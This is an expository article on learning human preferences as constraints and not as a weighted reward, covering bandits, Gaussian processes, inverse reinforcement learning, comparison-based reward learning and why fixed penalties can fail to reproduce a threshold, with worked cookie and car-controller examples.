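# Learning human preferences as constraints instead of as a reward function

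## Rewards, constraints and learning by trial

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, ratings and reactions. One proposal splits what people want into a *reward*, a number that a designer can write down and the system tries to maximize, and a *constraint*, a condition that the chosen option must meet however high its reward. Often the constraint is an *implicit constraint*, meaning that nobody has written it down and the system can learn about it only from how people react to particular options. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) argued for this split in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. In the slides of their conference talk, driving to the grocery store is the reward and following driving rules is the constraint. The older practice gives every quality a fixed weight and adds them into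 one reward.

*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) describes a food company that wants to make a low-calorie version of a popular cookie. A recipe is a list of quantities and baking times, from which the company can easily calculate the calories. To find out whether people like the taste, however, it has to bake the cookie and let them try it. People disagree with one another, and each person's opinion can change from day to day, so the company requires that at least 95 percent of the people who try the cookie like it.

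An experiment at Google gives an idea of how much work such tests take. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) reports 144 trials of chocolate chip cookies, optimised for taste alone, with no calorie limit. A tasting in Pittsburgh produced about 31 rating forms. In California the bakeries made around 1,000 cookies per recipe and received a median of about 56 ratings. That is a small sample for checking a 95 percent rule. If 53 of 56 tasters like a cookie, the share among all customers could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 98 percent.

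In the other example, from Lindner and colleagues, a car manufacturer has a set of ready-made controllers, the programs that steer and accelerate the car. The manufacturer wants the one that reaches the destination fastest, provided the ride feels safe and comfortable. A simulator gives the travel time, but judging how the ride feels may require drivers and passengers.

The split saves work in both cases. The cookie company can sort all its recipes by calories before it bakes anything, and once one recipe passes the taste test, the company doesn't need to test any with more calories. Gelbart and colleagues criticized earlier methods for measuring both qualities together, which could mean running a full tasting of a recipe that its calorie count had already ruled out.

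### The problem in one line

Both examples have the same form:

maximise r(x) over all x in X, subject to c(x) ≤ τ

Here X is the set of available options and x is any one of them. The designer knows the reward r(x) of each option but not its *constraint value* c(x), which is its score on the constrained quality. The *threshold* τ (tau) is the highest score allowed. An option with c(x) ≤ τ is *feasible*, and any other is *infeasible*. For the cookie, r(x) is minus the number of calories, c(x) is the share of customers who dislike the recipe, and τ is 0.05. For the car, r(x) is minus the travel time and c(x) is a score for how dangerous or unpleasant the ride feels.

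The threshold can be known or unknown. A company knows its 5 percent limit because it chose it, but nobody chooses the point at which a passenger stops feeling safe. Lindner and colleagues assume that the learner initially knows neither c nor τ.

### Arms, features and noisy answers

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses one option and sees only the noisy result of that choice. The options are called *arms*, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the car example, each controller is an arm, and a trial means running one controller in the simulator and asking a passenger whether the ride was acceptable. The answer is noisy because a ride that satisfies one passenger may annoy another, and it gives no direct information about the other controllers. A trial also doesn't change which controllers are available later, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead. In the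 textbook version the noisy result is the reward, but here the reward is known and the noise is in what people report about the constraint.

A *feature vector*, the list of measured properties that describes an arm, lets a trial of one arm count as evidence about others. Without it, a thousand controllers would need a thousand separate investigations. Lindner and colleagues used a simulated three-lane highway with one other car on it. Two features serve as rewards, one for how near the controlled car is to a target speed and one for how near it is to the right-hand lane. Six features determine the constraint value, which is *linear* in them, meaning that it is a weighted sum. The weights are 0.8 for closeness to the other car, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 for leaving the street, 0.3 for exceeding the speed limit, 0.05 for straying from the centre of a lane and 0.02 for pointing away from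 the direction of the road. The threshold is 1. The researchers chose these numbers themselves and used a formula in place of passengers, so the set-up tests learning methods and provides no evidence about what real passengers feel.

A drive in this simulation is a series of decisions over 20 steps, but it can be treated as a single arm. If each step adds a weighted sum of its features to the constraint value, then the value of the whole drive can be found by applying the same weights to each feature's total over the drive. One list of these totals is therefore enough to describe a complete controller. If the traffic or the controller varies at random, the list holds *expected* totals, which are averages over many drives.

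Suppose a controller strays from the lane centre for 4 steps, exceeds the speed limit for 2, and accumulates 0.1 for closeness to the other car and 1 for misalignment. Its constraint value is 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.90, which is feasible. One more step above the speed limit raises the value to 1.20, which is infeasible no matter how much travel time the controller saves.

Because the totals omit timing, the learner treats two drives with equal totals as the same arm, even if one spreads out its hard moments and the other bunches them together in a way that passengers would remember. The learner also only chooses among finished controllers and does not build a new one move by move.

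Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer chooses the features. In the simulation, the target-speed feature is the negative of the squared difference between the car's speed and 0.4, so a reward that is linear in this feature can rise as the speed approaches 0.4 and fall beyond it.

Because passengers' answers are noisy, the learner can't observe c(x) directly and has to estimate it. A *confidence interval* is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate objections from at most 20 percent of passengers, and 3 of the first 25 object to a controller. The estimate is 12 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 30 percent, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. If 24 of 200 object, the estimate is still 12 percent, but the interval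 narrows to roughly 8 to 17 percent, which is entirely below the limit. A controller is almost certainly feasible if its whole interval lies below the threshold, and almost certainly infeasible if its whole interval lies above it. More trials are needed only for controllers whose interval includes the threshold and whose reward could still turn out to be the best.

Statements like these involve two percentages. In the cookie rule, 95 percent is the share of people who must like the product. The second percentage is how sure the company wants to be that the share is that high. Gelbart and colleagues let the user set this second number, since no amount of tasting can make the company 100 percent sure.

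### Gaussian processes

Whether a preference acts as a limit is a separate question from whether the score behind it is linear. For taste, a designer might well accept the limit but doubt the linearity. The best Pittsburgh cookies had more than a hint of cayenne pepper, and Kochanski and colleagues suspect that large amounts made cookies awful. A weighted sum of ingredient quantities cannot rise and then fall as the amount of pepper increases. A designer who knew the right curve could add it as a feature, but usually nobody knows its shape. Researchers call such a function a *black-box function*, meaning one they can evaluate at chosen points but have no formula for.

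A *Gaussian process* is a model of an unknown function that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every point. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* (Wang, 2020) explains it through sets of curves. Before any tasting, the *prior* is the set of all curves that dislike might follow as the sugar in a recipe increases, with some curves more probable than others. Each tasting makes the curves that pass near its result more probable and the rest less so, and the updated set is the *posterior*. At any amount of sugar, the prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average height of the curves. The uncertainty is the posterior standard deviation, which is their typical distance from that average. About 95 percent of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

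What makes some curves more probable than others is the *kernel*, a formula for how similar two inputs are. If the kernel rates two recipes as similar, the model expects similar scores for them. A common choice, in the notation of Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, is

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where a sets how far the function ranges up and down and ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly it can change. Similarity is greatest when the two inputs are equal and fades towards zero as they move apart.

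A single tasting shows how this works. Suppose the score is dislike minus the threshold, so a batch is allowed if its score is zero or less. Suppose also that a = 1, ℓ = 50 grams of sugar, the prior mean is zero, and the noise in each tasting has a standard deviation of 0.5. One batch with 250 grams of sugar gets a score of −1, well within the allowed range. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the general formulas. For one observation y at x′, they reduce to a posterior mean at x of k(x, x′)·y / (a² + noise variance) and a variance of a² − k(x, x′)² / (a² + noise variance).

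| Sugar in the recipe | Similarity to the tasted recipe | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Chance that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 g | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 300 g | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 72% |
| 400 g | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 50% |

At 250 grams, the prediction does not reach −1 because the model treats part of the good result as chance. The tasting still informs the prediction at 300 grams, but at 400 grams the model's estimates are the same as before the tasting. Tasting the 250-gram recipe again would reduce the standard deviation of its prediction to 0.33 whatever the result, because, as Wang notes, the uncertainty depends on where the observations are and not on their values.

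The accuracy of these percentages depends on the kernel. If the length-scale is 200 grams instead of 50, the same single tasting gives the 400-gram recipe a 79 percent chance of being feasible. Practitioners commonly fit the length-scale to the data, but a handful of tastings provides very little data for this.

### Three demands on a learner

How we judge a learning method depends on how much harm a bad trial does. In a simulator, a frightening ride hurts nobody, so the manufacturer can focus on finding the fastest feasible controller without needing too many passengers. This problem is called *best-arm identification*, and the number of trials needed to reach a correct answer with a stated probability is the *sample complexity*. Drug discovery can take the same form. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) consider a laboratory that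 wants the most potent drug among those that meet limits on toxicity and solubility, with a separate experiment for each property. They fix the acceptable probability of error and minimize the number of tests. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) instead fixes the number of trials and minimizes the probability of error.

A company that sells every batch while it experiments will want low *regret*, the reward lost over all trials compared with always choosing the best allowed arm. Regret alone is a poor guide when there is a constraint. A cookie that everyone dislikes may have fewer calories than the best allowed recipe, so baking it would lower regret. The learner therefore needs a separate rule about infeasible trials.

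The strictest such rule is *safe exploration*, which requires every trial to be feasible, not only the final choice. A car that learns on public roads would need something like it. Google's cookie experiment in California faced a mild version. The cookies were served as part of the normal dessert selection, so the food service insisted on being able to veto or edit any recipe before it reached customers. The chefs mostly used that power early on and later grew more relaxed about odd suggestions.

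These demands conflict. Lindner and colleagues built a toy problem with ten arms spaced evenly between 0 and 1, where reward and constraint value both equal the arm's position and the threshold is 0.25. They compared three ways of choosing the next trial. Picking the most uncertain arm among those not yet ruled out found the answer in the fewest trials. Picking the highest-reward arm from the same group took longer. Picking the highest-reward arm among those already shown to be feasible, which is how they adapted two earlier safe, regret-minimising methods, was particularly slow. The comparison tested only the first demand, which those earlier methods were not designed to meet, but the reason for the gap is general. The learner is estimating a slope from noisy readings, and readings far from zero give the most precise estimate. In this problem, one trial of an infeasible arm near the top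 of the range is as informative as at least sixteen trials of any feasible arm.

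## Preferences as a weighted sum of features

The researchers who built the highway simulation made up its weights. To build a car that suits real people, a designer must get the weights from those people. The older practice of adding everything into one reward needs even more weights, because speed must have one too. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They considered themselves competent drivers but did not believe they could confidently write down the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

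### Weights from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterizing all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. There are always many. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all, since every action is then as good as every other. The learner therefore needs some further assumption to choose among them, and Popović and colleagues, in a poster on a later method, describe the usual one: the reward is linear in a set of features,

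R(s) = w · φ(s)

where s is the state of the world at one moment, φ(s) is its feature vector and w is the list of weights.

One reason for this assumption is that a table with one reward per state works for a small problem but not for a highway, which has infinitely many states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell replaced the table with a weighted sum of feature functions, which leaves only a few weights to find.

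Abbeel and Ng found another advantage. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the action in each state. Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that policy π accumulates on average, with later moments counting for less. The policy's expected reward is w · μ(π), so, like the constraint value of a drive, it depends only on the weights and these totals. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, a learner that matches the expert's feature totals to within ε will come within ε of the expert's expected reward, even if it never learns the weights.

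The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not quite linear, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

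The algorithm can output a mixture of policies, with one chosen at random before each drive according to set probabilities. Suppose the expert makes two close approaches to other cars on every drive. A mixture that splits drives equally between a policy with no close approaches and a policy with four has the same average. If the other totals also match on average, the mixture and the expert score equally under a linear reward, though passengers on the drives with four close approaches might prefer the expert.

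### Weights from comparisons

A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, and people do not always want what they demonstrate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Basu and colleagues in which people preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did. Asking people for scores instead of demonstrations is also difficult. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), contrasts asking someone to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with asking which of two manoeuvres is safer.

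Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built a learning method on the easier question. The system shows a person two *trajectories*, meaning two complete courses of movement, and the person picks one. The reward of a trajectory ξ is R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists its feature totals. People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how they choose. In the common logistic form, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability depends only on the difference in reward:

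P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two trajectories have equal rewards, the person picks each with probability 50 percent. A reward difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better trajectory to 73 percent, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95 percent.

The learner keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible list of weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each list by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, since doubling every weight does not change the ranking of trajectories.

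Suppose there are two features, speed and closeness to another car, and, for simplicity, only three possible lists of weights, each with probability one third. Trajectory A has a speed total of 5 and a closeness total of 3. Trajectory B has totals of 3 and 1. A is better by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on closeness. The person picks B.

| Weights (speed, closeness) | R(A) − R(B) | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
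|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, −0.28 | 1.36 | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.60, −0.80 | −0.40 | 60% | 33% | 37% |
| 0.28, −0.96 | −1.36 | 80% | 33% | 50% |

The first answer made the hurried driver in the top row unlikely but barely separated the other two. A better next question offers more speed for the same difference in closeness. Suppose A is now 4 better on speed and 2 worse on closeness. The middle driver would probably choose A, and the cautious driver would probably choose B. If the person picks A, the probabilities of the hurried, middle and cautious drivers become 23, 48 and 29 percent. If the person picks B, they become 1, 25 and 74 percent.

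Sadigh and colleagues automated this choice of question. Their method constructs two trajectories that the car could physically follow, looking for the pair whose comparison should eliminate the largest volume of possible weights. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed to converge. In simulated driving, their method reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or construct new trajectories.

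Choosing the questions that eliminate the most volume can lead to questions that nobody can answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour and asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better. They instead chose questions by *information gain*, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. If two trajectories are identical, the person's choice is random whatever the weights are, so the information gain is zero. In the example above, repeating the original question would yield about 0.12 bits and the improved question about 0.19. A comparison can yield at most one bit, which is why researchers in this area put so much work into choosing questions well.

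### The driving simulator

Much of this work used the same two-dimensional driving simulator. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, list four features: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading, and distance to other vehicles. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives formulas for a similar set. The simulator records the position, heading and speed of the controlled car and of one human-driven car. Lane centres lie at −0.17, 0 and 0.17 across the road, and the lane feature measures the distance to the nearest of them. The speed feature is −(v − 1)², which is highest at a speed of 1. The heading feature is the sine of the car's angle, which is highest when the car points straight along the road. For collisions the formula is

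−exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²))

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the cars across and along the road. The feature equals −1 if the cars are in the same place and −0.05 if one is a full unit ahead of the other in the same lane. If the cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes it is −0.82, not far from the value for a complete overlap.

Learning the weights determines how much the collision feature matters, but it doesn't correct a shape like that one, because the designer's formula fixes how danger falls with distance. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* reports that these features are enough to produce reasonable driving, but hypothesizes that they cannot fully describe a driver's reward or tell driving styles apart. Its method therefore adds features computed by a small neural network, which it trains on people's answers to the same kind of comparison.

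For their highway experiment on learning preferences as constraints, Lindner and colleagues used a simulator that Sadigh and colleagues had built for learning preferences as rewards.

### A fixed price for safety

With two features, a weighted sum has the form

R = a·(speed) − b·(danger)

with a and b positive. One extra unit of danger lowers the reward by b, and b/a extra units of speed restore it exactly. In the worked example that price is 0.3 units of speed for the hurried driver, 1.3 for the middle one and 3.4 for the cautious one. To learn the weights is to learn this price, and the linear form carries two commitments about it. Enough speed can make up for any loss of safety. And the price is the same whether the car is already dangerously close to another or has the road to itself.

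Fixed trade-offs between features are still in use. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for learning driving preferences from language and physical corrections, the "true" preferences in one set of scenarios have weights of 5 for speed, 40 for traffic cones and 50 for other cars. One unit of the car feature therefore counts as much as ten units of the speed feature, however many units have already accumulated. The weight of cones relative to speed changes between scenarios, from 8 with cones alone to 4 with cones and a puddle. The experimenters chose these numbers, so they are not evidence of how drivers feel, but they show what the model requires somebody to specify.

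In the simulator, the speed feature gives a stationary car −(0 − 1)² = −1 at every step, and the collision feature gives −1 for a step spent in exactly the same place as another car. With equal weights, the reward therefore penalises a step of waiting as much as a step of total overlap. Suppose the designer makes the collision weight 20 times as large, and a car can get past an obstruction at full speed by overlapping another vehicle for two steps. The penalty for the collision is at most 40, so colliding gets a higher reward than waiting for more than 40 steps. On a short drive, such a long wait never comes up. A heavy enough weight can therefore sometimes have the same effect as a limit, though for some sets of options no weight will.

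Nonlinear features relax only one of the two commitments. If the designer uses the square of danger, the penalty for added danger grows as the car gets closer, but enough speed can still offset it. If the designer sets a threshold on danger instead, no amount of speed can make up for exceeding it.

A linear constraint still lets the constrained features trade off against each other at a fixed rate. In the highway experiment, a step above the speed limit adds 0.3 to the constraint value, and reducing the closeness total by 0.375 subtracts the same 0.3. Using a constraint removes only the fixed rate between these features and the reward, so a general objection to fixed rates applies to linear constraints too.

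### Rewards of unknown shape

Researchers can also keep the reward function without assuming it is linear. Popović and colleagues had already fitted a Gaussian-process reward to demonstrations, and Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fitted one to comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Their reward is R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ)), where Ψ(ξ) is a short list of features and f is a function of unknown shape. The choice model is nearly the same as before, but it uses a bell-curve formula instead of the logistic one.

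When the data are yes-or-no answers instead of numerical scores, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so the researchers approximate it with one centred on the most probable function. Comparisons also leave the level of the reward undetermined, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The researchers therefore set the reward of one arbitrary reference point to zero. The undetermined level is a more serious problem for a designer who wants a limit, because comparisons alone cannot locate a threshold.

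In simulation, the researchers generated answers from a known reward and gave the learners up to 200 questions. When the true reward was linear in the features, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. The Gaussian process did better when the reward was quadratic in the features. In that case, the linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs, depending on how well a linear function fit the reward.

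They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot and did not know where the targets were. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three learning methods, plus five random questions as a test, and then rated the best shot each method found.

| Model of the reward | How it chose questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
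|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | At random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear model failed because a weighted sum of speed and angle can only favour harder or softer shots and shots further to one side. Its maximum always lies at the edge of what the robot can do, so it could never prefer a target in the middle. The researchers picked the task partly for this property, and there were only 50 test answers across all participants, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks. A designer who knew where the targets were could also have used the distance to each one as a feature and kept a linear reward. The study does show that a wrong assumption about the reward's shape can spoil the result even when the questions are well chosen.

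A Gaussian-process reward can also vary the penalty for danger. It could penalise a gap of three car lengths very little and a gap of half a length heavily, and a steep enough drop in reward between them would look much like a limit. But the usual kernels favour smooth functions, so the learner would need many comparisons near the drop to reproduce it, and a large enough gain from other features could still outweigh any finite drop.

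### How many comparisons are enough

Mini-golf with ten people cannot show how such methods behave over thousands of questions. Theorists have studied this as a bandit problem in which the learner picks two options in each round and observes only which one the person prefers. The regret of a round is

(P(best preferred to x) + P(best preferred to x′) − 1) / 2

where x and x′ are the two options shown. If people would prefer the best option to x 80 percent of the time and to x′ 60 percent of the time, the regret is 0.2. It is zero only when both are as good as the best. A useful method has total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average per round falls towards zero.

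Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, describe the linear case as well understood and prove a guarantee for functions of unknown shape, if the kernel is known and the function is not too irregular for it. Their algorithm picks the two options together, a promising candidate and its strongest challenger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most Γ√T, where Γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T answers could reveal about the function. Γ grows very slowly with T for smooth kernels but much faster for the *Matérn* kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions.

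*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bound to √(ΓT). For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5 and three features, Γ grows roughly as √T. The earlier bound is then proportional to T, so it doesn't guarantee that average regret falls as T grows. The new one is proportional to T^0.75, so the bound on average regret halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

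The new algorithm also removes a constant from the earlier bound that can be very large. When one option is overwhelmingly better than another, people choose it nearly every time, so their answers give almost no information about how much better it is. To account for this, the earlier bound includes the square of a factor that exceeds 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5. The new algorithm works in rounds of many comparisons. In each round it selects the pairs with the most uncertain estimates, then discards every option that is unlikely to be the best. Later comparisons are therefore between options with similar utilities, where each answer is more informative.

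Finding a nearly optimal option takes as many comparisons as numerical scores, up to a constant factor. That factor could matter a great deal to a company paying for tastings. Kayal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 275 restaurants, using comparisons derived from the existing star ratings of 20 Yelp users. It had lower regret than the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues. Because the comparisons were derived from ratings, the test shows how efficiently the algorithm searches, but not whether the choice model describes people accurately.

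*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends these guarantees to decisions made step by step. The learner runs two policies from the same starting point and is told only which episode was better overall, not which step made the difference. The paper gives an algorithm with manageable running time and proves that its regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes for every Matérn kernel. The guaranteed rate is very slow: for a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5 and three dimensions of state and action, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4,000 times as many episodes. This is an upper bound, so actual learning may be much faster.

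In all these results, the regret from choosing a bad option is only the amount by which its reward falls short of the best option's. A terrifying ride would probably lose a comparison, but the regret does not treat it as forbidden.

### Four combinations

Either a reward or a constraint can be linear or of unknown shape, which gives four kinds of method.

| | Linear in the features | Unknown shape |
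|---|---|---|
| Preference as part of the reward | Abbeel and Ng; Sadigh and colleagues; Bıyık, Losey and colleagues | Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues; Pásztor and colleagues; Kayal and colleagues; Pavlovic and colleagues |
| Preference as a constraint | Lindner and colleagues | Gelbart and colleagues |

Gelbart and colleagues combined a threshold with a function of unknown shape in 2014, eight years before Lindner and colleagues published their linear method. Lindner and colleagues describe methods like the earlier one as mostly extending existing search procedures by rules of thumb. Returning to linear functions made it possible to prove how many trials are enough. Amani and colleagues (2019) and Moradipari and colleagues (2021) had already studied linear constraints in bandits. Lindner and colleagues dropped two requirements of that work, that the learner must also discover the reward and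 that it must keep every trial feasible.

Their first results on preference constraints therefore use the same kind of function as the reward learning of 2004 and 2017. The learner still computes a weighted sum of features, but compares it with a threshold instead of subtracting it from the reward. Any advantage over a linear reward must come from the threshold. If a Gaussian-process constraint outperformed a linear reward, the Gaussian process's flexibility could explain the whole difference, so a fair comparison would use a Gaussian-process reward.

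## What a constraint expresses that a fixed penalty does not

The case for learning constraints depends on what the threshold adds, and its parts are spread over many papers. Reconstructed as a single argument, it consists of four claims:

1. People judge some qualities, such as safety, by a threshold.
2. A fixed penalty cannot reproduce a threshold.
3. A learner can find the threshold from an affordable amount of feedback.
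4. What it has learned stays valid when the task changes.

The argument for learning constraints needs all four claims. If passengers trade comfort against speed, for instance, a threshold misdescribes their preferences. And if some fixed penalty always leads to the same choices as the threshold, the designer might as well keep the reward function. How people judge, how hard their feedback is to collect and how well constraints transfer are mostly questions for experiments. The claim about penalties is mathematical, and three controllers are enough to test it.

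### Three controllers

Suppose the car manufacturer has three controllers, and discomfort may not exceed 5. The last three columns give the reward minus the discomfort multiplied by a *penalty weight*, a fixed number the designer picks.

| Controller | Reward | Discomfort | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.75 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
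| C | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3 |

The constraint selects B, because A is over the limit and B has a higher reward than C. The penalty selects A for any weight below 0.75 and C for any weight above it. No weight selects B, because B beats A only if the weight is more than 1 and beats C only if the weight is less than 0.5. A designer who gradually raises the weight will see the choice jump from a very rough ride to a very gentle one.

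Consider an imaginary controller halfway between A and C, with a reward of 7 and a discomfort of 5. At any penalty weight, its score is the average of A's and C's, so it can't beat the better of the two. B has the same discomfort and a lower reward, so it scores lower still, and no weight selects it. If B's reward were 8, it would lie above the line between A and C, and any weight between 0.5 and 1 would select it. Whether any weight selects a controller therefore depends on which other controllers are available.

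Even with a continuous range of options, a fixed penalty may not be able to produce the answer that a constraint gives. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos(x) is about 0.87. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every weight above 1, which leaves the allowance unused. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives π/6 or any other point in between.

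Ramirez and colleagues also note that a weight does work under standard conditions if the cost and constraint functions are both *convex*, meaning that each function's value at a blend of two options is never higher than the corresponding average of its values at those options. Some weight then makes the constrained answer optimal. A designer usually can't tell in advance whether the trade-off curve has a dent at the limit, because finding out requires solving the constrained problem first.

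Suppose a new task doubles all the rewards, to 20, 12 and 8. B is still the best feasible controller. But a weight of 1, which selected C before, now selects A, with a score of 11 against 7 for each of the others. The designer could get C back by doubling the weight, if they know how the new reward compares with the old one. Even a change of units can cause this problem, since measuring travel time in half-minutes instead of minutes doubles every time-based reward without changing the ride. It does not affect the limit on discomfort, which is in units of discomfort.

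### Penalising only the excess

A different kind of penalty does select B. Instead of charging for all discomfort, the designer can charge only for the part above the limit:

reward − w · max(0, discomfort − 5)

The scores are then 10 − 4w for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so any weight above 1 selects B. When the rewards double, the weight must be above 2, and a weight of 100 would work for both tasks. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism because optimisation textbooks list them as methods for solving constrained problems.

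This penalty contains the threshold, so a designer who uses it has written the constraint in another notation, and a learner would still have to find the number 5 from people's reactions. The claim about penalties therefore holds only for a fixed weight on the constraint value itself, which cannot in general reproduce a threshold. The linear rewards of Abbeel and Ng and of Sadigh and colleagues have this limitation as long as discomfort enters as an ordinary feature. A Gaussian-process reward could in principle learn the bend at 5.

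### The reply from duality

Defenders of a single reward have a good answer to the three controllers. It comes from *Lagrangian duality*, a standard way of turning a constrained problem into a weighted one. For a weight w of zero or more, define

L(x, w) = r(x) − w · (c(x) − τ)

where r(x) is the reward, c(x) the constraint value and τ the threshold. For a feasible option, c(x) − τ is zero or negative, so L(x, w) is at least as large as the reward. The highest value of L over all options is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, whatever the weight. The *dual problem* is to find the weight that makes this bound as low as possible.

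Of the three controllers, A has the highest value when w is below 0.75, so the bound is 10 − 4w. When w is above 0.75, C has the highest value and the bound is 4 + 4w. The bound is lowest at w = 0.75, where it equals 7. The best feasible controller has a reward of 6, and the difference of 1 is called the *duality gap*.

The gap closes if the manufacturer can mix controllers. Suppose the car tosses a fair coin before each ride and runs A on heads and C on tails. The average discomfort is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, exactly at the limit, and the average reward is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Mixing makes every point on the line between A and C available, and B lies below that line. A penalty weight of 0.75 therefore supports the constrained optimum. The penalty failed to select B because a mixture of A and C was better.

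Half of those rides, however, have a discomfort of 9.

Whether that matters depends on what the limit is for. If the limit were a fleet's annual fuel budget, the coin toss would be a good solution, because a trip that uses less fuel offsets one that uses more. But one passenger's gentle ride does nothing for another who has had a frightening one. The coin toss satisfies a *constraint on averages* but not a *constraint on each trial*, which rules out A entirely and makes B the best choice again.

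The formula c(x) ≤ τ does not specify whether a designer wants to limit discomfort on every drive or only on average, because c(x) can be a controller's average discomfort over many drives. A controller with a discomfort of 9 on half its drives and 1 on the rest averages 5, so it would satisfy a limit of τ = 5 on the average.

A designer can be explicit by changing what gets averaged. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues recommend *indicator costs*, which are 1 when an unwanted event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of an indicator cost is how often the event happens, so a designer can state the limit without inventing a scale. The cookie company's rule already has this form, with a cost of 1 for each customer who dislikes the recipe and a limit of 0.05. If the car manufacturer assigns a cost of 1 to every ride with a discomfort above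 5, the coin toss has an average cost of 0.5. A limit of zero rules out A, while a limit of 0.1 would allow A on one ride in ten and B on the others, for an average reward of 6.4.

With this cost, a fixed penalty works too. Any penalty above 4 per bad ride selects B, because it brings A's score below 6. But as with the penalty on the excess, somebody has to know where the line between a good and a bad ride is before they can compute the cost.

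### Decisions made step by step

Most of the formal results concern the *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions with a reward to maximise and limits on expected accumulated costs. These limits apply to averages, and policies can choose their actions at random.

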